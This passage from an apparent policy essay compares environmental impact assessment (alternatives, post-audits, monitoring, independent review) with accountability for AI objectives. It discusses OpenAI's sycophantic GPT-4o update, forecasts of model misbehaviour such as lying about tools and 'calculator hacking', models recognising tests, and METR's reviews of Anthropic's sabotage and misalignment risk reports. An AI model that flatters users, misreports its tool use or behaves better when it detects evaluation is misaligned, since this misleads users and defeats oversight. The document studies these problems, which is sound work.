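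Another rule could have given hospitals more information. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that, under a rule finalised in late 2023, developers of certified health-record software had to disclose 31 facts about how they had built, tested and maintained each AI tool. In January 2026 the department proposed removing these AI "model card" requirements entirely to reduce burdens on developers, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* from ONC, its health technology office.

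### Reward Reports and behaviour specifications

Comparing objectives after release is much easier if the developers kept a record of their choices. Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 as a way to keep such a record. Mehta and colleagues describe the reports as having six sections, which cover the objective, later changes to it, how the system might fail, which outside organisations it will deal with and how it will be accountable to them.

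A Reward Report covers the objective much more directly than Canada's questionnaire, which asks only about the general type of training data. If the maker of the health tool had filled one in, "total medical costs" should have appeared as what the tool was optimising, and a doctor might have questioned that choice. The form also asks for the designers' motives, which could lead them to mention the options they rejected, but none of the sections Mehta and colleagues describe is specifically for those options. A regulator could add one and require a line for each rejected label or reward, with the reason and any test results.

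Some AI developers now publish long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things. These documents reveal more about a company's values than most Reward Reports would, and they give outsiders a standard for judging a chatbot's answers.

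But a specification describes the behaviour the company wants, which can differ from the behaviour it rewards in training. Obermeyer and colleagues would call these the ideal target and the actual target. Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution gives the weights in the reward model or the results of training on other rewards, so a reader cannot tell how much honesty matters relative to a pleasing tone when the two conflict. The goblins in ChatGPT came from this kind of gap, between the description of a personality and the reward used to train it.

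An assessor needs both documents. For each important passage in the specification, the company could name the reward or test meant to produce the behaviour, and the alternatives it tried. Companies may object that rivals would copy their rewards or that users would learn to exploit them. A company could give the full version to a regulator and publish a summary, although the public would then depend on the regulator to notice what was missing.

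### What a comparison would cost

Training a large model a second time just to see the effect of another objective could be extremely expensive. This is a strong objection to requiring full retraining, but a weaker one to other ways of comparing objectives. The health researchers trained three prediction models on the records of fewer than 50,000 patients, which costs very little compared with training a large language model. For a chatbot, developers would have to repeat only the tuning, not the more expensive training before it.

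Developers can sometimes compare labels before training a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduces AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed clearly between Black and White patients when the label was total costs, but not significantly when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the difference remained whichever label the researchers used.

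Another cheap method is to re-score existing outputs. A chatbot company could take 10,000 saved pairs of answers and score them with both the current reward and one that gives honesty more weight. If the preferred answer changed in 3,000 pairs, people could read a sample of those and decide which reward they agreed with. Sheth and colleagues similarly ranked the same patients twice. However, a chatbot trained on the new reward would write different answers, including some that exploited that reward in ways no saved answer does, and re-scoring would miss these.

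The company could reveal some of that behaviour by tuning a small model on each reward and comparing what the models write. But a small model may be unable to find a loophole that a larger one would exploit, as Cursor's coding model did once it became more capable. A staged rollout tests the real system by giving two versions to separate groups of users. It costs more, exposes users to any harm, and may end before the harm appears.

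A law could combine these methods in proportion to the stakes. It might require re-scoring for every objective on a company's shortlist, small runs for the few whose results differed most, and a staged rollout only for systems with very large effects.

The company would still have a reason to fill its shortlist with options it knew would lose, as agencies have done under NEPA. One remedy would be to let outsiders nominate at least one objective before training begins. In the hospital's case, a patients' group might have proposed predicting illness.

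## Predicting harms and checking the predictions

A comparison of alternatives depends on its forecasts. When the highway agency reports that the marsh route would destroy 10 hectares and the northern route 2, both numbers are predictions. Checking such predictions requires a post-audit, in which someone returns after construction to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### What the post-audits found

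An American post-audit from 1987 checked 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 impact statements. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, and even fewer effects were completely unexpected. But only 30% of the effects were close to their forecasts without qualification, and almost as many forecasts passed mainly because they were vague.

A larger British study, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), covered 28 projects with planning permission. The researchers visited the sites, interviewed people and read documents to check 865 predictions.

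| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

The study's accuracy rate of 79% counts only the 488 predictions that the researchers could check. If all the others were wrong, the overall rate would be 44%, and if they were all right, it would be 88%. The main obstacles to checking were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording and timing problems.

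Forecasts for mines did much worse. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, by Maest and Kuipers, compares forecasts with later measurements at 25 American metal mines. At 19, mining had raised pollution in rivers or groundwater above permitted levels. At 16, measures meant to prevent pollution had failed, and for most of the mines the impact statement had overestimated how well such measures would work. These problems were more common at the 15 mines close to water and with rock likely to release acid or metals, so regulators could have identified the riskiest sites in advance.

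The researchers chose the mines partly by how easily they could get data, and Earthworks, a group that campaigns against destructive mining, made the full report possible. Still, the 25 mines broadly resembled the 71 whose documents Maest and Kuipers had reviewed. The results from the 25 mines are a reason to worry about mitigated findings of no significant impact, which depend on mitigation measures working. If the viaduct over the marsh works as badly as many of the mines' safeguards did, the harm could be significant.

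Campaigners have also checked forecasts of greenhouse gas emissions. The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Emissions expose report* found that one in five fossil fuel projects was emitting significantly more than its owners had estimated, with no valid explanation. Some projects emitted less than forecast, mostly because they had closed or were running below capacity. An auditor who compared only the totals might have mistaken these for cautious forecasts.

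Predicted benefits need checking too, because officials often use them to justify environmental harm. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared the promised and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia. They point out that hardly anyone monitors such benefits after approval. A forecast of jobs or tax revenue can therefore sway a decision without anyone later finding out that it was exaggerated.

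### Forecasts that cannot fail

Suppose the statement for the bypass says that the road "may affect nesting herons". No post-audit could prove that wrong, because it is consistent with the number of herons rising, falling or staying the same. A forecast that the number of nesting pairs will fall from 40 to between 30 and 35 within three years is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong.

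A prediction can be uncertain without being vague. An ecologist who gives a 70% chance of losing at least five pairs admits uncertainty but still makes a claim that others can check, at least across many such forecasts. EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that assessors tend to avoid expressing uncertainty. It suggests that some are unaware of the uncertainty, while others want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

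The small number of surprises is also weaker evidence than it looks. The British researchers found only six unpredicted effects across the 28 projects, but they could find one only if there was a measurement, a document, a visible sign or someone who remembered the change. If nobody had counted the herons before construction, for example, the researchers could not show that they had declined. An effect can also count as anticipated if the assessor listed it without predicting its size, as many early American statements did with social effects.

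Post-audits also leave out projects that never went ahead. If a statement predicts severe damage and the agency abandons the project, nobody can test the forecast. A simple accuracy rate also gives every forecast equal weight, so an assessor could be right about noise, dust and traffic but wrong about a poisoned aquifer and still score 75%.

These studies suggest that assessors' forecasts are often reasonably accurate when they are precise enough to check and someone collects the data. The studies provide much less evidence about harms that an agency had reason to neglect, because the agency is least likely to forecast those precisely or measure them later.

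### Why agencies seldom go back

NEPA does not require agencies to monitor a project after they approve it. In *Monitoring*, a student paper at Duke University, Bjorkland (2012) argues that agencies often write their studies to satisfy the procedure rather than to guide decisions. Bjorkland concludes that where monitoring did take place, it showed that impact statements had been wrong about the direction or size of an effect. Bjorkland's conclusion is harsher than the British one, though agencies may be more likely to monitor projects they already expect to cause trouble.

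The highway agency needs its impact statement to get the bypass approved. After that, a post-audit costs money and can only confirm the agency's forecasts or embarrass the agency by showing they were wrong. The staff who made the forecasts have probably moved on to another project. Residents have a stronger interest in the results, but they rarely have the data.

Even determined outsiders struggle to get the records needed to check predictions. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006), the full report on the mines, describes the search for documents as "more arduous and protracted than we imagined". No single archive held all the NEPA documents, and the technical reports behind them were extremely hard to obtain. Some states kept water quality measurements in convenient electronic files, while others had only disorganised paper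 copies.

American officials have recognised the problem for decades. The *NEPA Effectiveness Study* called monitoring and adaptive management "The Challenge for the Future". A 2003 task force report to the Council on Environmental Quality included a chapter on the subject, and in 2010 the Council drafted guidance on monitoring and mitigation.

A legal duty helps only if someone enforces it. Canada's 1992 assessment law provided for follow-up programmes meant to check whether predictions were accurate and mitigation worked, as *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* explains. In Australia, the department that administers the main national environmental law attaches conditions to its approvals. But the Australian National Audit Office found that the department did not rigorously assess whether developers met these conditions, and could not show that the conditions were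 appropriate.

### Karkkainen's case for monitoring and correction

In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen (2002) argues that NEPA relies too heavily on a single forecast, made before a project starts, that is bound to be inexact and open to dispute. Agencies fear that a court will find their study inadequate, so they write long, expensive and uninformative statements. Or they avoid the full statement by promising mitigation, and nobody checks whether the harm stays below the threshold that would require one.

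Karkkainen would require agencies to monitor the effects of their projects and adjust the mitigation accordingly. For the bypass, the state could install water gauges on both sides of the road before construction. If the water on one side fell more than an agreed amount, the state would have to add culverts. The original forecast could then be shorter, because a mistake in it would no longer go unnoticed for the life of the road.

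Monitoring cannot replace forecasts, because some harm is irreversible. Gauges can show that a marsh is drying out in time to save it, but measurements cannot restore a valley flooded by a reservoir. The agency also loses most of its options once the road is built. It can add culverts to the marsh route but can hardly move the road north, so it still needs a forecast to choose between the two routes.

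Monitoring can fail for the same reasons as prediction. American data on the general condition of air, water and wildlife have large gaps, and an agency that writes vague forecasts may also put its gauges where they are unlikely to detect harm. EIANZ warns that adaptive management needs a strong framework, well-chosen measurements and an effective response. Without these, a commitment to adapt could become another promise that nobody checks. Developers may also dislike an open-ended duty to adapt, since they cannot know at the start how much the corrections will cost.

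These objections justify keeping the forecast and deciding on the response in advance, but not leaving the results unmeasured. They are also weaker for software, because a developer can withdraw a bad version quickly.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI tested this advantage by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

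OpenAI tunes its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

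As a simplified example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. The company adds two new signals, each of which scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher and has a weight of 0.3. Either signal alone cuts the honest answer's lead by 0.12, to 0.08. Together they cut it by 0.24, which puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. A company that tested each signal separately would miss the problem, just as separate studies of the bypass and the warehouse would miss the loss of the herons.

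Before releasing the combined update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure things like thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. The thumbs-up ratings were also part of the new reward, so this part of the test could show that the model's answers were getting more approval, but not whether they deserved it.

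Some of the company's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests it ran before release measured it. The company therefore decided to release the model without measuring honesty with users, a value it had already considered.

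OpenAI chose favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models early and to explain the known limitations of each update. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

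This is the company's own account, and it omits the test scores and any estimate of how many people acted on bad advice. It shows that monitoring after release can work quickly, but flattery is easy to notice within a day or two. A gradual loss of sleep, or growing dependence on a chatbot for company, could go on for months before anyone connected it to an update.

### How well developers can predict a model's behaviour

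OpenAI has since tried to make predictions that it can check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the closest thing AI has to an environmental post-audit. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, deleted the old model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replacements showing each kind was the forecast. To test the forecast, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations after release.

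They compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking with the model's behaviour between 7 and 21 days after its release. The table gives six of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
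| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. But the actual rate was three times the forecast for emotional reliance and 21 times the forecast for calculator hacking. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

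Across this and earlier releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). That sounds impressive, but a forecast is useful only if it beats a simple guess. The researchers compared theirs with the assumption that nothing would change, using the formula

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

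where N is the number of answers checked, K is the number that showed the behaviour and p is the predicted probability. A lower loss is better, and a confident forecast that turns out badly wrong gets a high one. "The model may sometimes fabricate facts" has no loss at all because it supplies no value for p.

By this measure, the forecasts were more accurate than the no-change guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate on average. They did better on behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were more accurate than the guess for eight of 11.

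The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual approach of testing a model on prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with seven for the older tests. When smaller changes are included, it got 20 of 27 right and the older tests got 16. The full set of 27 is a better guide for a regulator, because nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Two of the three releases had already happened when the researchers made their predictions.

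The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. Because they published every version, readers can see that the original forecasts did not beat the no-change guess either. An AI law should require the same openness about revisions.

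Older tests may do worse partly because models can recognise them. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records of a model at work came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each set of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user.

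The simulation cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each received one answer a week, a fault at that rate would appear 2,500 times a week. The method also replaces only one answer at a time, so it could miss a harm that builds up over a long relationship with a chatbot. And it measures what the model writes rather than what happens to the reader, so a count of answers flagged for emotional reliance, for example, does not show how many people have become dependent.

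The forecasts also cover only the 20 behaviours that somebody chose to track. Sycophancy is not one of them, although OpenAI may test for it separately. The researchers did search for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and calculator hacking is a fairly common behaviour.

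Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tool use or long tasks, which were rare in the old conversations. Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they worked at OpenAI and had the private data, so an outside forecaster would still need the company to publish the real rates to check a forecast.

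### Writing a forecast that can be checked

A useful forecast specifies a measure, a group of people, a threshold and a date, and commits the company to publishing the result. If the video company in the earlier example wanted to reward watch time, its forecast for teenagers' sleep might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average sleep on school nights, from a daily diary |
| Group | Users aged 13 to 17, compared with a random group who keep the old system |
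| Threshold | Expected loss of 5 minutes a night, and no more than 10 |
| Date | 90 days after launch |
| Publication | Full results by day 120, whatever they are |

The random comparison group matters because sleep also changes with exams, holidays and the weather. If teenagers' sleep typically varies by about an hour around the average, 2,000 diaries in each group would measure the difference to within about 4 minutes, which is enough to tell a loss of 5 minutes from no loss. Detecting rare behaviour takes much larger samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens once in 100,000 answers, the company would have to check about 300,000.

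The company should give its best estimate as well as a limit. If it gave only a limit, it could choose one too loose to exceed, such as a promise that teenagers will lose no more than three hours of sleep. A regulator could then compare the estimate with a guess of no change, as Williams and colleagues did. Over several launches, this would show whether the company's forecasts were useful. The company should also choose its measure before it sees any results, and publish the original forecast beside any later revision.

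A forecast should also come with a planned response, which would put Karkkainen's idea into practice. The video company might promise to restore the old objective within a week if teenagers lost more than 10 minutes. It would need to decide in advance how to handle a result too close to the limit to be certain. For example, it could treat the limit as exceeded unless the whole margin of error was below it. Like the assessment, the forecast could remain in force until the objective changed.

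OpenAI could have written such a forecast for the GPT-4o update. It might have predicted that, in a random sample of conversations about personal decisions, the new model would endorse a plainly harmful plan in no larger a share of its answers than the previous model did. To write that prediction, someone would have had to decide how to measure sycophancy, and would have discovered that the release process had no test for it. OpenAI could have used its A/B test to check the prediction early, before the full release.

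Williams and colleagues suggest that developers include their predictions and the later results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. These would also fit in Reward Reports, where designers already state what they expect to happen. Both kinds of document are voluntary, and a company with disappointing results could stop publishing them, so a law would have to require companies to report the results as well as the predictions.

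A forecast can only cover harms that someone has identified, so the company could set aside part of its monitoring for open questions. For example, it could interview a random sample of users three months after launch and ask what has changed in their lives. If several teenagers said they had stopped seeing friends, the next forecast could include time with friends, with its own measure and threshold.

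## Who writes the assessment and who checks it

The people who forecast a project's harms often want it to go ahead. The state could write its own impact statement for the bypass. Congress amended NEPA in 1975 so that state agencies could prepare statements for federally funded projects, provided a federal official guided the work and evaluated it independently. Since 2023 the law has let private sponsors prepare their own studies too, under an agency's supervision. Agencies and sponsors without enough staff hire consultants.

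The 1978 rules required consultants who prepared a full statement to declare that they had no financial interest in the project's outcome. A firm can sign that declaration honestly and still hope for another contract from the same client, and that hope can affect the study without anyone lying. For example, a consultant who calculates that the embankment would dry out between 5 and 15 hectares of marsh might write "at least 5 hectares" in the summary and put the full range in an appendix.

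The environmental lawyer Michael Gerrard sees an advantage in this closeness. Authors who work beside a project's designers can tell them about a problem while the plans are still easy to change. An outside author may not see the plans until they are finished. If Gerrard is right, handing the study to an independent body could make it more candid but lead to fewer early redesigns. The sponsor could instead remain the author, as long as it faced consequences for ignoring the findings.

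### Specialists inside the agency

NEPA changed whom agencies employed. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied its effects on the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, and the Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Both needed more biologists and other environmental specialists to write impact statements. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* gives the example of a dam-building agency that hires fisheries scientists because it has to study fish. These scientists probably value fish more than the agency's civil engineers do and may gradually change its culture.

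But a few biologists in an engineering office are easy to ignore. Taylor argued that they gained influence because informed outsiders, such as conservation groups and wildlife agencies, could contest the published statement. A biologist could warn a manager that critics would attack a weak chapter on fish, which gave the manager a selfish reason to listen. The specialists, in turn, gave the outsiders a written analysis to check.

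A simplified calculation shows how this might work for the bypass. Suppose the state's biologist asks for extra culverts costing $200,000, and a successful challenge to the study would cost the state $5 million in delays. If outsiders have a 10% chance of noticing the problem and winning, ignoring the biologist has an expected cost of $500,000, so the culverts are worth buying. If no outsider understands marsh drainage and the chance falls to 1%, the expected cost is $50,000 and the biologist loses the argument. The northern route costs an extra $6 million, so the biologist could not win an argument for it in either case.

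Taylor similarly observed that specialists were better at winning modest changes than at stopping projects their agency was committed to, and that they had little influence where no informed outsiders were watching.

Two agencies in NEPA's early years are a narrow basis for a general rule. NEPA's influence is also hard to separate from that of other changes at the time. Ackerman (1990), in *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service*, describes the law and the agency as evolving together over twenty years. Other laws of the 1970s protected endangered species and required forest planners to work in teams from several disciplines, so the Forest Service would probably have hired some of these specialists even without NEPA.

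An AI company could copy the first half of the arrangement by hiring a psychologist to study teenagers' sleep. If Taylor's explanation is right, the psychologist would have little influence unless someone outside the company could read the study and dispute it.

### Outside checks on environmental statements

Other agencies are often well-informed critics because they employ their own scientists. They are most effective when they control a permit. In the Idaho case described earlier, the Bureau of Land Management could insist on protecting the trout because the watershed project needed its approval. An agency without a permit to withhold can only try to persuade, and it may soften its criticism of a department whose help it will need later.

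Section 309 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to comment publicly on other agencies' impact statements. If the EPA finds a project environmentally unsatisfactory, it must refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, but it cannot veto the project. Referrals have been rare, perhaps because the threat of one usually settles the dispute or because the EPA avoids confronting other departments.

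The EPA's reviews have been harder to follow since 2018, when the agency stopped grading draft statements. It had graded each one on the project's harm and the quality of the study, so readers could quickly see where it objected. A statute still requires the EPA to comment, but the detailed procedure for referrals was lost when the government-wide NEPA rules containing it were repealed in 2025.

In the Netherlands, the reviewer is the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, which has no projects of its own. For each case, it assembles a panel of independent experts, who check whether the study contains the information needed for a decision. The commission publishes their advice, but the public authority in charge makes the decision. The favourable Dutch evaluation cited by Ortolano and Shepherd covered the whole system, so it does not show how much the commission contributed.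 Since 2024 the commission's review has been compulsory for government plans but optional for individual projects, so an authority can decline a project review even when the study is weak and most needs one.

Public comment can reach people whom no official would think to invite, such as the farmer who knew about the floodwater. But commenters usually work unpaid and to a deadline, relying on what the agency has published. Friesema and Culhane had some success as commenters, but a resident without their experience would probably achieve less.

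Critics of the bypass can at least hire their own hydrologist and visit the marsh. A parent who suspects that a recommender system is making a child lose sleep cannot inspect the system's objective, and may never learn that the company has studied the question.

### How company incentives reshape an assessment

In Selbst's view, impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure and the people building it could estimate them but have too little incentive to do so. The builders then have to write the assessment themselves, because nobody else has the knowledge. AI fits this description because private companies develop almost all AI systems in secret, including those that governments use.

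Selbst expected companies to reinterpret the duty in line with their own priorities. Suppose a law requires a company to assess what harm its recommender system could do to its users. The compliance department turns this into an internal form about legal exposure, on which engineers state whether the company has parents' consent to process children's data. The engineers answer truthfully and the company files the form, but nobody has considered whether the system harms users' sleep.

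Selbst still thought the requirement could be worthwhile, because regulators who know little about a system are likely to write rules with unintended consequences. But he recognised that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and that if they use it to require assessments, they may never get stronger rules. He also accepted that some uses, such as facial recognition, might justify strict regulation straight away.

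### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes regular risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed the parts of several reports that concern misaligned models and the automation of research. These reviews reveal little about everyday values that AI objectives omit, such as sleep, but they do show what an outside reviewer can find in a company's account of itself.

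The arrangement began with a trial in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. METR considered the review a step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but warned that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game them.

Anthropic's next report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

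One answer is about 6% of a sample of 16. Even if all 16 people had answered "no" and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of its staff might have answered "yes" (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Someone who read only Anthropic's summary would have had no obvious way to spot the missing answer.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because its own tests and other later evidence suggested that the model could not do such research. If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review seems to have improved the document.

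The August 2026 report was much more detailed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he welcomed 186 pages of mostly new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. His praise assumed that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not really an outside check.

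METR reviewed two parts of the August report under very different conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions.

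METR had far more access for the part on automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR still got more than it had expected.

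### What the August report understated

This access let METR compare the public report with the private one. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

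A difference as small as 0.03 matters here because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic's public sentence could have been true and still have left readers too confident that the models were well below the threshold. A company that wrote "no significant effect on sleep" when its estimate was just below its own limit would mislead people in the same way.

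The correction also came late. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it could have made more progress in those 16 weeks than it previously would have made in seven months.

### What the public could not see

On the same day, METR released a wider study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its rivals progress faster.

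The public could examine METR's analysis of a combined benchmark score. Its main estimate was that scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader with only this analysis could conclude that the rate of progress had barely increased or had almost tripled. Much of the case for "about twice" therefore rests on evidence that readers cannot check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

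METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful safeguard because readers otherwise can't tell whether something was withheld or there was nothing to report. Still, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

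The dispute has since reached the British parliament. The chair of a House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full study. The company declined, saying that public disclosure could help other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

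### How independent METR is

METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which the four participating companies could withdraw or redact information. METR reported that, apart from cases it identified, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, just as a Dutch authority with a weak study can now skip the commission's review.

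In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access, and cited bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

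METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is soft on Anthropic. It criticised the February survey, disputed the August wording and drew attention to the redactions. But in both R&D reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. That may be correct, and outsiders cannot tell how a less friendly reviewer would have read the same documents.

Anthropic's terms have changed since Gyges wrote. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive the promised access, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in the company's offices and that it cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings,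 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The new terms prevent Anthropic from censoring the evaluators' conclusions, but the company still controls who is invited and what evidence readers see.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Taylor's mechanism depends on contact between specialists inside an organisation and critics outside it. Anthropic's staff could tell METR things that test scores do not show. According to Brinsa, one researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress.

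An employee who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably say less in all of them. A company could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may discuss with the evaluator. The evaluator should also choose whom to interview, since managers might otherwise send the people with the most reassuring views. Staff would need a private way to contact the evaluator. A regulator or arbitrator could settle disputes about confidential information before anyone lost a job.

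### What a reviewer needs to see

An omitted value leaves few traces in a finished product, so a reviewer has to look at how the company made its choices. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a check mainly of a system's results after its release, and "assurance" for a review that also examines the process that produced them, from the first idea onwards. Their method includes separate interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, users and the people affected by the system.

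Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the method was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. They did not test whether a better process leads to better outcomes, so the evidence supports using interviews to find problems more than to fix them.

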